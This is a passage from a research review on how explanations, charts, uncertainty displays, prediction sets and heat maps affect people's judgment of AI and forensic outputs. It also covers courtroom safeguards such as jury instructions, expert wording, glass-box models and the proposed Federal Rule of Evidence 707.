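When people cannot check an explanation, other programs might check it for them. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied questions about photographs that participants could not see, a situation blind users of such systems face every day. An AI answered each question and explained its answer. Other programs then scored the explanation on whether its details matched the photograph and whether it ruled out the other possible answers.

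One question was what time of day a photograph showed. The AI answered noon, citing a clock on a building and the shadows, but the right answer was afternoon. To score the details, a language model turned them into yes/no questions, and a model that could see the photograph answered them. The second model confirmed half the details, for a score of 0.50. To score how well the explanation ruled out other answers, a program blanked out any answers the explanation mentioned and estimated how strongly the rest supported each option. The results were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost zero for the others. Dividing 0.98 by the total gives 0.57, which is low because the explanation fitted afternoon almost as well. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, low enough to warn a user that the answer may be wrong.

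On one of two sets of questions, showing the combined score raised participants' accuracy at judging the AI's answers by 11.1 percentage points compared with an explanation alone. The rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points and the rate of disbelieving right ones by 5.3. This is one of the clearer improvements in sensitivity in the research on explanations. But He and colleagues left out "unsure" responses, so some of the gain could have come from people declining to judge the hardest cases.

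The scores were more useful when they better matched the AI's accuracy, and random scores did not produce the same improvement. Calling the number "AI confidence" instead of naming the quality it measured made little difference, so in practice it worked as a confidence score that came from checking the explanation. Users then have to decide whether to trust the checker, which can also make mistakes.

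### Explanations that people cannot verify

Someone who wants people to accept a wrong answer can exploit the same weakness. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 participants right answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with explanations written to convince. When participants said they based their rating mainly on the explanation, they trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones, but when they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted the wrong answers much less. They also trusted wrong answers more on harder questions, which they were presumably less able to check.

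The study measured stated trust rather than decisions. Participants also reported the basis for each rating themselves, so those who spotted an error may have credited their own knowledge. Even so, the contrast fits the rest of the evidence. An explanation helps people resist a wrong answer when they can check the explanation against something they know or can see, such as the walls of a maze, a passage of text or a document on the screen. Otherwise, they can judge it only by how convincing it sounds, and explanations for wrong answers may sound just as convincing as those for right ones.

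An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. The figures for Brazil and South America reveal the error only to readers who compare them rather than skim. An explanation of drug interactions might let a pharmacist find a mistake but only reassure a patient.

A juror, like the patient, usually cannot look anything up. An expert's general account of how a program compares bullets is the same whether a match is right or wrong, as is the label "algorithm". The grid of scores for a specific pair of bullets is more informative, because a juror can see whether the high scores form the expected diagonal. But the program also produced those scores, and a juror cannot independently check whether it compared the scratches correctly.

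## Pictures, charts and displays of uncertainty

A picture can add information to a machine's conclusion or only decorate it. When a program matches a bullet to a gun, a photograph of the gun looks the same whether the match is right or wrong, so at most it makes people believe every such conclusion a little more or a little less. A chart showing how uncertain a particular match is could help them decide whether to believe it. Lawyers and psychologists have worried mainly about decorative pictures, and much of the evidence for that worry has not held up.

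### Brain images

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, asked students to read short articles about brain research, some with a brain scan whose coloured areas only repeated what the text said. In the first experiment, 156 students read invented articles whose conclusions did not follow from the data. One conclusion was that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics both activate the temporal lobe. Students agreed more strongly that the reasoning made sense when an article had a brain scan than when it had a bar graph or no picture.

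In the second experiment, 128 students gave slightly higher ratings with a scan than with an equally colourful map of brain activity, though the difference was not quite significant on a two-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article, and those who saw a scan agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The effect sizes were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40. The scans seemed to raise ratings whether or not the reasoning was sound, since they did so both for articles with faulty reasoning and for the BBC article, which McCabe and Castel considered free of such errors.

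Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this finding but struggled to reproduce it. They repeated the original study's third experiment, which had found the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their data with the original data, the brain scan raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. Only one of the ten new experiments found a statistically significant effect, and it barely reached significance.

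Words about the brain were more persuasive than pictures of it. Michael and colleagues also repeated a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. The replication found the same effect, of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The original experiment found little or no effect on good explanations. If that is right, such language makes good and bad explanations harder to tell apart, which is worse than making both more convincing.

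A brain scan may add little to a text that already mentions the brain. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, 2015) reported that irrelevant neuroscience text improved people's ratings of an explanation, but adding a brain image to the text made no further difference.

*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (Schweitzer and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments with 1,476 jury-eligible Americans acting as mock jurors. They read summaries of criminal cases in which an expert testified that the defendant had a mental disorder. Adding brain images to spoken testimony about the brain had no detectable effect on verdicts, recommended sentences or judgments of culpability. Testimony about the brain did more than ordinary clinical testimony to persuade jurors that the disorder had reduced the defendant's self-control, but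 it did not change their verdicts.

Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019) reviewed the later research in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* and also concluded that brain images have no special persuasive power. But the older belief persists. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) opens with an imagined scene in which the reader is a juror, struck by how authoritative and compelling a set of coloured scans appears.

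### Charts that repeat the text

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University made a similar claim about charts. In their experiments, published online in 2014 and in print in 2016, people read about a new drug, and some also saw a graph that added no information. Newswise's *Blinded by non-science* reports that 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed in the drug, and that trivial graphs or formulas can make people think a product is more effective.

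Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the graph had simply helped people understand how well the drug worked. In four replications with 623 people, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably by very little.

There are other reasons to doubt the original result. Discover's *Three Years Later* reported that journals had retracted several of Wansink's other papers, though not this one, for problems such as unreliable data. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only the one attempt to repeat the work, which it records as a failure. There is little reason to expect a redundant chart to persuade people, though nobody has shown that it never does.

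### Photographs beside a claim

Photographs have a better-supported effect, which psychologists call "truthiness". People are somewhat more likely to believe a claim when a related photograph appears beside it, even if the photograph provides no evidence for it. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight experiments on this effect with 1,676 people. One claim, that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, appeared alone, with a photograph of macadamia nuts, or with an unrelated photograph of a rubbish bin.

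The effect depended on what else participants saw. The table converts the published results of seven of the experiments into approximate percentages for a person who cannot tell which claims are true and would believe half of them without photographs.

| What each participant saw | Believed with a related photo | Believed with an unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | 56% | 50% |
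| Claims with one type of photo, mixed with claims without photos | 57% | 46% |
| Claims that all had the same type of photo, or all had none | 49% | 48% |

The small differences in the last row are not significant. Newman and colleagues think people notice when a claim feels easier to process than the others and take that ease as a sign of truth. If every claim has a photograph, none stands out. People may also search a photograph for support for the claim, like the participant who accepted the one about macadamia nuts because they "kind of look like peaches".

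Most of the experiments used equal numbers of true and false claims, so they could show whether photographs helped people tell the two apart. Newman and colleagues found that photographs had no consistent effect on this ability. Related photographs made people say "true" more often whether or not the claim was true.

More recent results are mixed. King-Nyberg (2025), in *The photo-truthiness effect*, confirmed the effect in six preregistered experiments but found that it varied between claims, and that a photograph sometimes reduced belief. The study also found some evidence that photographs had more influence when people answered quickly. Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, found no such bias, either immediately or after 48 hours. In their study, feedback on whether statements were true was better at helping people tell true from false when it came with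 a photograph, so a decorative picture may be useful beside a correction.

The effect extends to judgments of witnesses. In *Truthiness and law*, Derksen, Giroux and colleagues asked people to read short accounts of someone witnessing an offence. In both experiments, people rated the witness as more credible when a related but irrelevant photograph accompanied the account. Extra irrelevant text had no significant effect.

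Courtroom trials often resemble the conditions in which photographs had an effect, because one expert may show slides while the other only talks. But the photograph experiments measured quick judgments of trivia or ratings of credibility, not verdicts. Pictures had no clear effect in the bullet-matching study by Rogers and Vanderplas, where each participant read only one version of the testimony.

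### Visual aids for DNA testimony

Visual aids might help jurors understand evidence, or they might only make it more convincing. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010) measured both effects in *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*. They showed 470 jury-eligible Australians a 35-minute murder trial online, narrated by actors. Six groups learned that DNA from the crime scene matched the defendant's, and a seventh learned that the tests were inconclusive. The six groups also saw an 18-minute tutorial in which an expert explained DNA profiling and the chance of a random match. Two of these groups had a tutorial in words alone, and the other four had visual aids for some or all of it.

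The tutorial itself helped. People who received it answered 24% of 19 multiple-choice questions correctly beforehand and 61% afterwards. The group without an expert improved from 22% to 38%.

Visual aids added little. On the 16 questions about profiling, people gained an average of 6.8 correct answers with visuals and 6.3 without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.096). The study's summary overstates this result by presenting it as evidence that multimedia aided comprehension.

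The visuals had a clearer effect on belief, and it favoured the defence. People who saw them put the probability that the defendant was the killer at 80% on average, compared with 86% for those who only heard the tutorial. They were also less confident in their verdicts. Fewer voted to convict (56% against 65%), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson see the lower figures as an improvement because the case was weak. They also report that visuals seemed to correct the judgments of jurors who knew little about DNA. Among jurors who heard the tutorial in words alone, 75% of low scorers on the final test convicted, compared with 47% of high scorers. There was no such gap among jurors who saw visuals. However, jurors took the test after the tutorial, so the visuals may have affected their scores, and the groups being compared were no longer strictly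 random. All six groups also heard the same incriminating match, so the study cannot show whether visuals would help jurors give a strong match more weight than a weak one.

Participants' opinions of the tutorial were a poor guide to how much they learned. 95% found it useful and 78% found it easy to follow, but those who found it easy learned less than those who found it hard. A court that chose visual aids by asking jurors which they liked could easily choose less effective ones.

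### Ways to draw uncertainty

A graphic showing uncertainty can change with each output, unlike a decorative photograph. A bus app's model, for example, may give a probability to every possible arrival time, but many apps show only one time, such as "12 minutes", which hides how far off the prediction could be.

The simplest addition is an interval, such as a bar from 7 to 18 minutes, that should contain the actual arrival time in 90% of cases. Unlike a bar, a density plot shows whether the bus is more likely to come in 8 minutes or in 12, because its curve is higher at more likely times. The probability that the bus arrives before a given time is the area under the curve to the left of that time, which is hard to judge by eye.

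A quantile dot plot replaces the area under a probability curve with dots that people can count. To show when a bus might arrive, the designer divides the predicted arrival times into, say, 20 equally probable slices and draws a dot in the middle of each, stacking dots that fall close together. Each dot represents a 5% chance. If two dots lie to the left of the time a passenger will reach the stop, there is about a 10% chance that the bus will already have gone. The passenger can then decide whether to leave earlier, depending on how much missing the bus would matter.

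Kay and colleagues (2016) designed dot plots for showing bus arrivals on phone screens. *Uncertainty displays using quantile dotplots or cdfs improve transit decision-making* (2018), a follow-up cited in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), also covers cumulative distribution functions (cdfs), curves that show the probability that the bus will have arrived by each time. The dot plot supports good decisions here because passengers know how bad it would be to wait or to miss the bus, and they can use the display to weigh one against the other.

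A chart has less to show for a yes/no conclusion, because the uncertainty is usually a single probability. A picture of 20 dots with 17 coloured blue contains the same information as a confidence score of 85%, but the format may still matter. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested advice on skin-cancer screening and found that people adjusted their reliance to well-calibrated uncertainty when the display expressed it as a frequency, but that good calibration alone was not enough. An example of such a frequency is the number of similar cases out of 100 in which the AI is right.

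*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment with 445 people and three datasets. Some participants made decisions alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment found benefits across several ways of representing uncertainty, which suggests that the information mattered more than the style of drawing. However, the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which presented probabilities as plain numbers, showed that accurate probabilities do not always help.

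Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, asked a small group of lay people to think aloud while using a decision aid with and without information about its uncertainty. Seeing this information made people slow down and examine the predictions more critically, and they relied on the aid less blindly. The study was too small and too qualitative to show whether they also rejected more of the correct predictions.

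Even people who know a task well can misread these displays. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users tried a prototype that displayed the uncertainty of its forecasts graphically. Only 5 of the 44 comments about the display or its explanation were positive, and one user asked how the forecast uncertainty differed from the forecast. A note on how to read the display did not resolve the confusion. Lay people who see such a display once, without practice, will probably find it at least as hard to read.

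### Lists that usually contain the right answer

When there are many possible answers, a machine can express uncertainty by listing several of them. Conformal prediction builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that a chosen share of them contain the right answer. Suppose developers have 1,000 photographs of birds whose species they know. They record the probability their program gave to the correct species in each photograph, and in 900 of them it was at least 8%. For every new photograph, the program then lists each species to which it gives at least 8%. If the new photographs resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the right species.

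A longer list indicates more uncertainty. A clear photograph of a robin may produce a list of one species, while a blurred brown bird produces a list of seven. But the 90% rate is an average over all photographs. If the lists are right for 97.5% of easy photographs and 60% of hard ones, and four fifths of the photographs are easy, the overall rate is 90%. Someone who assumed that this rate applied to a hard photograph would trust its list too much.

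The list also omits information that the program has. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a list does not show which of its members are more credible. The list "finch, sparrow, bunting" could mean that the program rates a finch as by far the most likely or all three as equally likely. A calibrated probability for each answer would show the user which.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a trial with 450 people on three tasks, including identifying objects in photographs and emotions in written comments. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw lists of a fixed length, and 50 saw prediction sets. Both types of list contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists in all three tasks. The effect sizes were between 0.4 and 0.7, which means that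 a randomly chosen person with prediction sets would do better than one with fixed-length lists about 61% to 69% of the time.

Two features of the prediction sets could explain the advantage. They were shorter on average, so people had fewer options to consider, and their length showed how uncertain the model's prediction was. The trial cannot separate these effects. A list also takes time to read, and in the emotion task people were fastest without one.

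Prediction sets did worse in another trial, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), in which 600 people labelled images. On images like those the model had learned from, people were less accurate with prediction sets than with a list of the model's top few answers. On unfamiliar types of image, where the model's probabilities were less reliable, people were more accurate with the sets. The length of the sets probably matters, because sets for hard images have to be long to include the correct answer at the intended rate, and users must then search through many wrong answers.

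In the same trial, people tended to rely too much on the model's predictions, even when its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Prediction sets therefore seem most useful when a model is given unfamiliar cases, which is also when an ordinary confidence score is most likely to mislead. Average accuracy is only indirect evidence of sensitivity, because it does not show how willing people are to choose an answer outside the list when the list is wrong.

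A prediction set would be less informative for a forensic comparison, which has only two possible answers. The set would usually contain "same source", "different sources", or both. If it contained both, jurors would learn much the same as they would from an examiner who called the result inconclusive.

### Heat maps

A developer can make a heat map of what influenced a program's conclusion about an image by covering each small patch in turn and recording how far the program's score falls. Patches that cause a large fall when covered appear red, and the others appear blue. If a program identifies a dog as a wolf, the map may show whether it relied on the animal's face or on the snow behind it.

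Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who created the LIME method, studied that kind of mistake. They trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by the presence of snow and showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the program before they saw which parts of the images it used, and three did afterwards. The explanation helped because the flaw was visible in the picture and the students knew that snow was a bad way to tell the animals apart.

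Many errors do not show up in a heat map. A program can use the right part of a face and still match it to the wrong person, and the heat map would look much the same as one for a correct match. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas asked people to estimate ages from photographs with a model's help. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding heat maps did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust. Even randomly generated maps made no significant difference.

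That result suggests that people do not use heat maps to check the machine, since a random map should have made them suspicious. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested heat maps and other visual explanations with nearly 1,000 people. The explanations encouraged trust even in incorrect predictions, and people could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Heat maps also did not improve accuracy in the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues. They are probably better for finding a general flaw across many of a program's outputs than for deciding whether to accept one answer.

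### A chart for a single case

Jurors usually have only one answer to judge. A useful chart for them might show two curves, one for the scores of bullets from the same gun and one for the scores of bullets from different guns, with a line marking the score in the case. The likelihood ratio is the height of the same-gun curve at that line divided by the height of the different-gun curve, so it is 40 if the same-gun curve is 40 times as high there.

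Such a chart would look different for strong and weak evidence, unlike a photograph of a barrel or an expert's general slides. It might make the difference between likelihood ratios of 10 and 10,000 more obvious than the numbers do, although the smaller curve would be almost invisible in both cases unless the designer changed the scale. The best evidence for displays of uncertainty comes from people who made repeated choices about images, forecasts and bus times. To learn whether the curves would help jurors, researchers would have to vary the score in a mock trial and check whether belief in a match rose more steeply with the likelihood ratio among jurors who saw the curves than among those who heard only the number.

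## Courtroom safeguards and whether they make jurors more discerning

A court can change the context in which jurors hear a machine's conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the traditional ways of attacking evidence that is shaky but admissible. Judges can also exclude the weakest evidence.

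A safeguard that makes jurors doubt good and bad evidence equally doesn't help them tell the two apart. To find out whether a safeguard does help, researchers have to vary the strength of the evidence as well as the safeguard. The clearest experiment of this kind is about an eyewitness rather than a machine.

### A warning from the judge

In 2012 the New Jersey courts released a detailed new jury instruction on eyewitness identification. It tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording, that a confident witness may be mistaken, and that an officer who knows which person in a line-up is the suspect may reveal this to the witness. Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted that the instruction would "revolutionize" how juries examine such evidence.

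Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the instruction on 335 online participants. Each watched a video of about 35 minutes in which a man stood trial for robbing and murdering a cashier. The case depended on a witness who had picked him out from photographs.

In the strong version, the officer running the line-up did not know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might be absent, and showed eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning, showed five photographs, and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The judge then read either the New Jersey instruction or a short one modelled on Florida's, which had general questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory. The New Jersey instruction directly covers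 several of the differences between the line-ups, including the number of photographs, for which it recommends a minimum of six. A juror who applied it should have discounted the weak identification but not the strong one.

With the short instruction, 23% of participants convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one. With the New Jersey instruction, 9% convicted on the weak identification and 12% on the strong one. The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by 14 percentage points in both cases and left the gap at 3 points. Participants hardly distinguished the two line-ups under either instruction, although the researchers had made the difference obvious.

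Conviction rates this low could have hidden some improvement, because convictions on the weak identification had little room to fall further. But participants also rated, on a six-point scale, how much the witness had influenced their verdict, and these ratings were well above the bottom of the scale. For the weak identification, the average rating was 4.40 with the short instruction and 4.15 with the New Jersey one. For the strong identification, the averages were 4.43 and 4.12.

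The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. With 80 to 88 people in each group, the verdicts are consistent with the instruction having widened the gap by up to about 16 points. Participants also did not deliberate, whereas a jury might have gone through the instruction's criteria together. However, participants in every group were confident that they had understood the judge, with average ratings between 5.5 and 5.6 out of 6.

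Timing may be part of the problem. The judge read the instruction at the end, so jurors had to recall how many photographs the officer had shown without having known that the number would matter. Papailiou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Indiscriminate scepticism can still be worth having in a criminal trial. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and that an instruction lowers the conviction rate by 14 points for guilty and innocent alike. The instruction would prevent 14 wrongful convictions and cause 126 wrongful acquittals, a ratio of nine to one. William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and someone who agrees would just about accept that ratio. They would reject the instruction if 950 of the defendants were guilty, because the ratio would then be 19 to one.

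### From warnings to lessons

The older *Telfaire* instruction, which US courts adopted in the 1970s, reminds jurors to consider whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. Papailiou and colleagues review several tests of it. In Greene's test, it nearly eliminated convictions when the identification was strong. Cutler, Dexter and Penrod found that it made jurors neither more sceptical nor more discerning.

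Pawlenko and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a 24-slide tutorial that taught jurors what makes an identification reliable. Their 293 participants, all undergraduates, read a short account of a murder trial. The table compares this tutorial with the two instructions.

| Safeguard | Convicted without it (weak, strong) | Convicted with it (weak, strong) | Gap between strong and weak |
|---|---|---|---|
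| *Telfaire* instruction, Greene's test | 3%, 41% | 3%, 7% | Fell from 38 points to 4 |
| New Jersey instruction | 23%, 26% | 9%, 12% | Stayed at 3 points |
| Slide tutorial | About 30%, about 30% | 16%, 55% | Rose from about 0 points to 39 |

In the last two rows, "without it" means with a standard instruction. The slides barely changed the average conviction rate but shifted convictions from weak cases to strong ones, as a safeguard should. The New Jersey experiment would have detected an effect that large, so the difference between the two results is probably real. It could come from the slides or from the participants, who were students and read about the case instead of watching it. One experiment with undergraduates is not enough to recommend slides to every court, and Papailiou and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the judge or an expert would present them.

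Jurors can learn about forensic science in the same way. The Australian DNA tutorial described earlier raised people's test scores, but the study could not show whether they also got better at telling strong matches from weak ones.

A lesson on machine evidence would need to cover factors that vary from case to case. Jurors could learn to ask whether the developers had tested a bullet-comparison program on guns of the same model, how clear the photograph was that police gave to a face-recognition system, or how many people's DNA was in a mixture. Error rates, which made jurors in an earlier experiment more cautious about fingerprints, are averages and do not show in which cases a method is most likely to fail.

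### Cautious wording and cross-examination

Courts also try to control what experts claim. Firearms examiners traditionally testified that every gun leaves unique marks and that they could conclusively match a bullet to one weapon. After criticism from scientists, a change in Justice Department policy, and rulings from several judges, many examiners now state their conclusions more cautiously.

Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, tested whether the modest wording works. They ran two preregistered experiments with about 200 mock jurors for each version of a criminal case. The versions included wording examiners use, wording government bodies recommend and wording judges have required.

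Jurors convicted more often when the examiner declared a match. How the examiner phrased the match did not affect verdicts or how likely jurors thought it was that the defendant's gun had fired the bullet, except that "cannot exclude the defendant's gun" lowered both. In the CSAFE summary mentioned earlier, that phrase still led to more convictions than "inconclusive", so its effect seems to fall between those of a match and no result.

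Whether jurors were wrong to ignore the other variations depends on what the examiners meant. If an examiner has found the same agreement between two bullets and only describes it in milder terms, jurors who give it the same weight are being consistent. Even so, the judge who ordered the milder wording has achieved little by it.

A firearms examiner may say "cannot exclude" because the marks on the bullet are poor or because a judge has forbidden anything stronger. Jurors cannot tell which, so a judge who imposes the phrase on every examiner lowers the weight jurors give to good comparisons as well as bad ones.

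In the second experiment, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier varied whether the defence cross-examined the examiner. They had predicted that cross-examination would reduce guilty verdicts for some wordings, but it did not. They conclude that it does not appear to affect individual jurors' verdicts or their perceptions of the testimony. A comparison of two groups of 200 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect between any two versions.

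This seems to conflict with the fingerprint studies, in which jurors gave the evidence much less weight once the examiner admitted that the identification could be mistaken. The difference may be that a clear admission gives jurors a reason to discount the evidence, while hostile questions to a calm expert may not. The firearms experiments also did not vary whether the examiner was right, so even a strong effect of cross-examination would have shown only that jurors became more sceptical.

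Cross-examination is even harder when the conclusion comes from a program. The lawyer can question the witness who presents the result, but that person may have only entered an image and printed the answer.

### A second expert

An opposing expert can explain weaknesses that the first expert did not mention or understand. Kaye and colleagues included an opposing expert in their filmed robbery trial, but every jury heard both experts, so the experiment cannot show what effect the second one had.

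The content of the rebuttal probably matters a good deal. Testimony that software sometimes fails applies equally to every trial, whereas an expert who has rerun the DNA software with a different number of contributors and obtained a much smaller likelihood ratio gives jurors a reason to doubt the result for this sample. If the ratio hardly changes, the prosecution can cite that in support of the original result. Testimony about such reruns could help jurors give more weight to sound results than to fragile ones, though they might also conclude that experts disagree about everything and ignore both experts. To find out, researchers would have to pair the same opposing expert with a sound analysis in some versions of a trial and a flawed one in others.

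A defence expert can rerun the software only with access to it, and courts have often refused to order this.

### The case for glass boxes

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that in criminal cases the government should use models that people can fully understand, which they call glass boxes, unless it has strong evidence for doing otherwise. A black box is a model that is too complex for people to follow, or whose workings the developer keeps secret.

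Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that complex models are more accurate, an assumption that has often led judges and scholars to tolerate black boxes. They point to research in which interpretable models matched or beat complex ones, and argue that black boxes do predictably worse in criminal justice because the data are full of errors. If a risk score visibly counts prior arrests, for example, a defendant can point out that one of them was someone else's, but nobody may notice the mistake if the score comes from a black box. They think the public gains nothing from the secrecy, so the government should have to justify any model that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot understand.

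Their best example is a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures. A federal judge, unusually, ordered the office to disclose the source code. Concerns about the program's accuracy came to light, and the office later stopped using the program. In a 2019 ruling on the same software, another judge noted that the estimated chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50% for samples with four or more contributors. Other courts have been less demanding. A Pennsylvania appeal court refused independent scientists access to a similar program in 2012, partly because the company could not sell it if it were free. In 2022 New York's highest court accepted another program although its developer had been involved in many of the studies validating it.

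Readable, or "glass box", models have not reliably helped lay people. In the experiments on New York flat prices, people who could see a simple formula were worse at noticing when it had gone badly wrong. There is little reason to expect jurors, who see one result once, to do better. The argument for glass box models is therefore weakest in its claim that they would let jurors understand the evidence, at least if understanding means being able to catch a mistake.

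The argument for readable models is much stronger when applied to lawyers and their experts, who have weeks to examine a model and a motive to find its faults. If they find one, the judge may exclude the result, or the opposing expert can tell jurors what is wrong with it in this case. Either way, jurors would benefit even if they never examined the model themselves.

The New York example also supports openness more than simplicity. The problems surfaced when someone outside the office could inspect the code, and they could have inspected a complicated program too if its code were public. The evidence on accuracy may not apply equally to every technology, because a model that predicts re-arrest from a dozen facts about a person is much easier to make readable than one that compares faces from thousands of pixels.

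### Rule 707 and the witness who pressed the button

US federal judges already screen expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system must meet these requirements for the system too.

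Rule 702 does not clearly apply to machine output when no expert testifies about it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a face-recognition result from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The same problem arises when a party submits a printout directly. A party could therefore avoid scrutiny of an unreliable program by not calling anyone who understands it.

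The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, advises the federal judiciary on evidence law. It drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version released for public comment on 15 August 2025. Under that draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's standards if Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

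Comments on the rule were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony. Others saw no problem for the rule to solve. One witness, whose statement appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none as of January 2026. But the search covered only generative AI, and if nobody challenges such evidence, there may be no ruling to find.

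The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might look like permission to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Many commentators also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some wanted the other side to receive advance notice.

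On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. The committee did revise the draft, and Furman sets out the new text.

It covers only "artificial intelligence", not everything machine-generated, and defines this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The party offering the result must give the other side reasonable notice and prove the same four things that Rule 702 requires. That party must ordinarily also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Several commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests, in which someone without a stake in the program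 checks its answers against known ones.

The notice requirement may matter as much to jurors' judgment as the expert does. It gives the defence time to find its own specialist and test the program, and without that preparation cross-examination is mostly guesswork. The redraft makes the expert's explanation a condition for admitting the result but does not require the jury to hear it. A judge could be satisfied at a hearing before trial, and jurors might then hear the conclusion without the explanation, from the person who ran the program.

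### What happened in the autumn

The committee planned to return to the redraft in October 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium that month on whether the rules on AI evidence were necessary, including Rule 901(c), a separate draft on deepfakes.

Accounts of the meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, focused mainly on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account, reports that at the opening panel an OpenAI lawyer doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Under the working draft of Rule 901(c), someone who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first need evidence. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. Such disputes still seem to be rare in federal courts. According to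 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had faced one.

A court may need both a deepfake rule, which concerns whether a recording is genuine, and Rule 707, which concerns whether an admitted machine conclusion is reliable. By early November, neither looked close to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

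### Treating an AI's output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University proposes closing the gap differently, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that what it asserts is true. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that nothing in the current rules squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. If the officer had heard the same thing from a neighbour, the hearsay rule would usually exclude it.

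The proposal has the advantage of using law that judges apply every day. It would still admit some AI statements, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions, and Bellin thinks this framework is surprisingly well suited to deciding which statements to admit.

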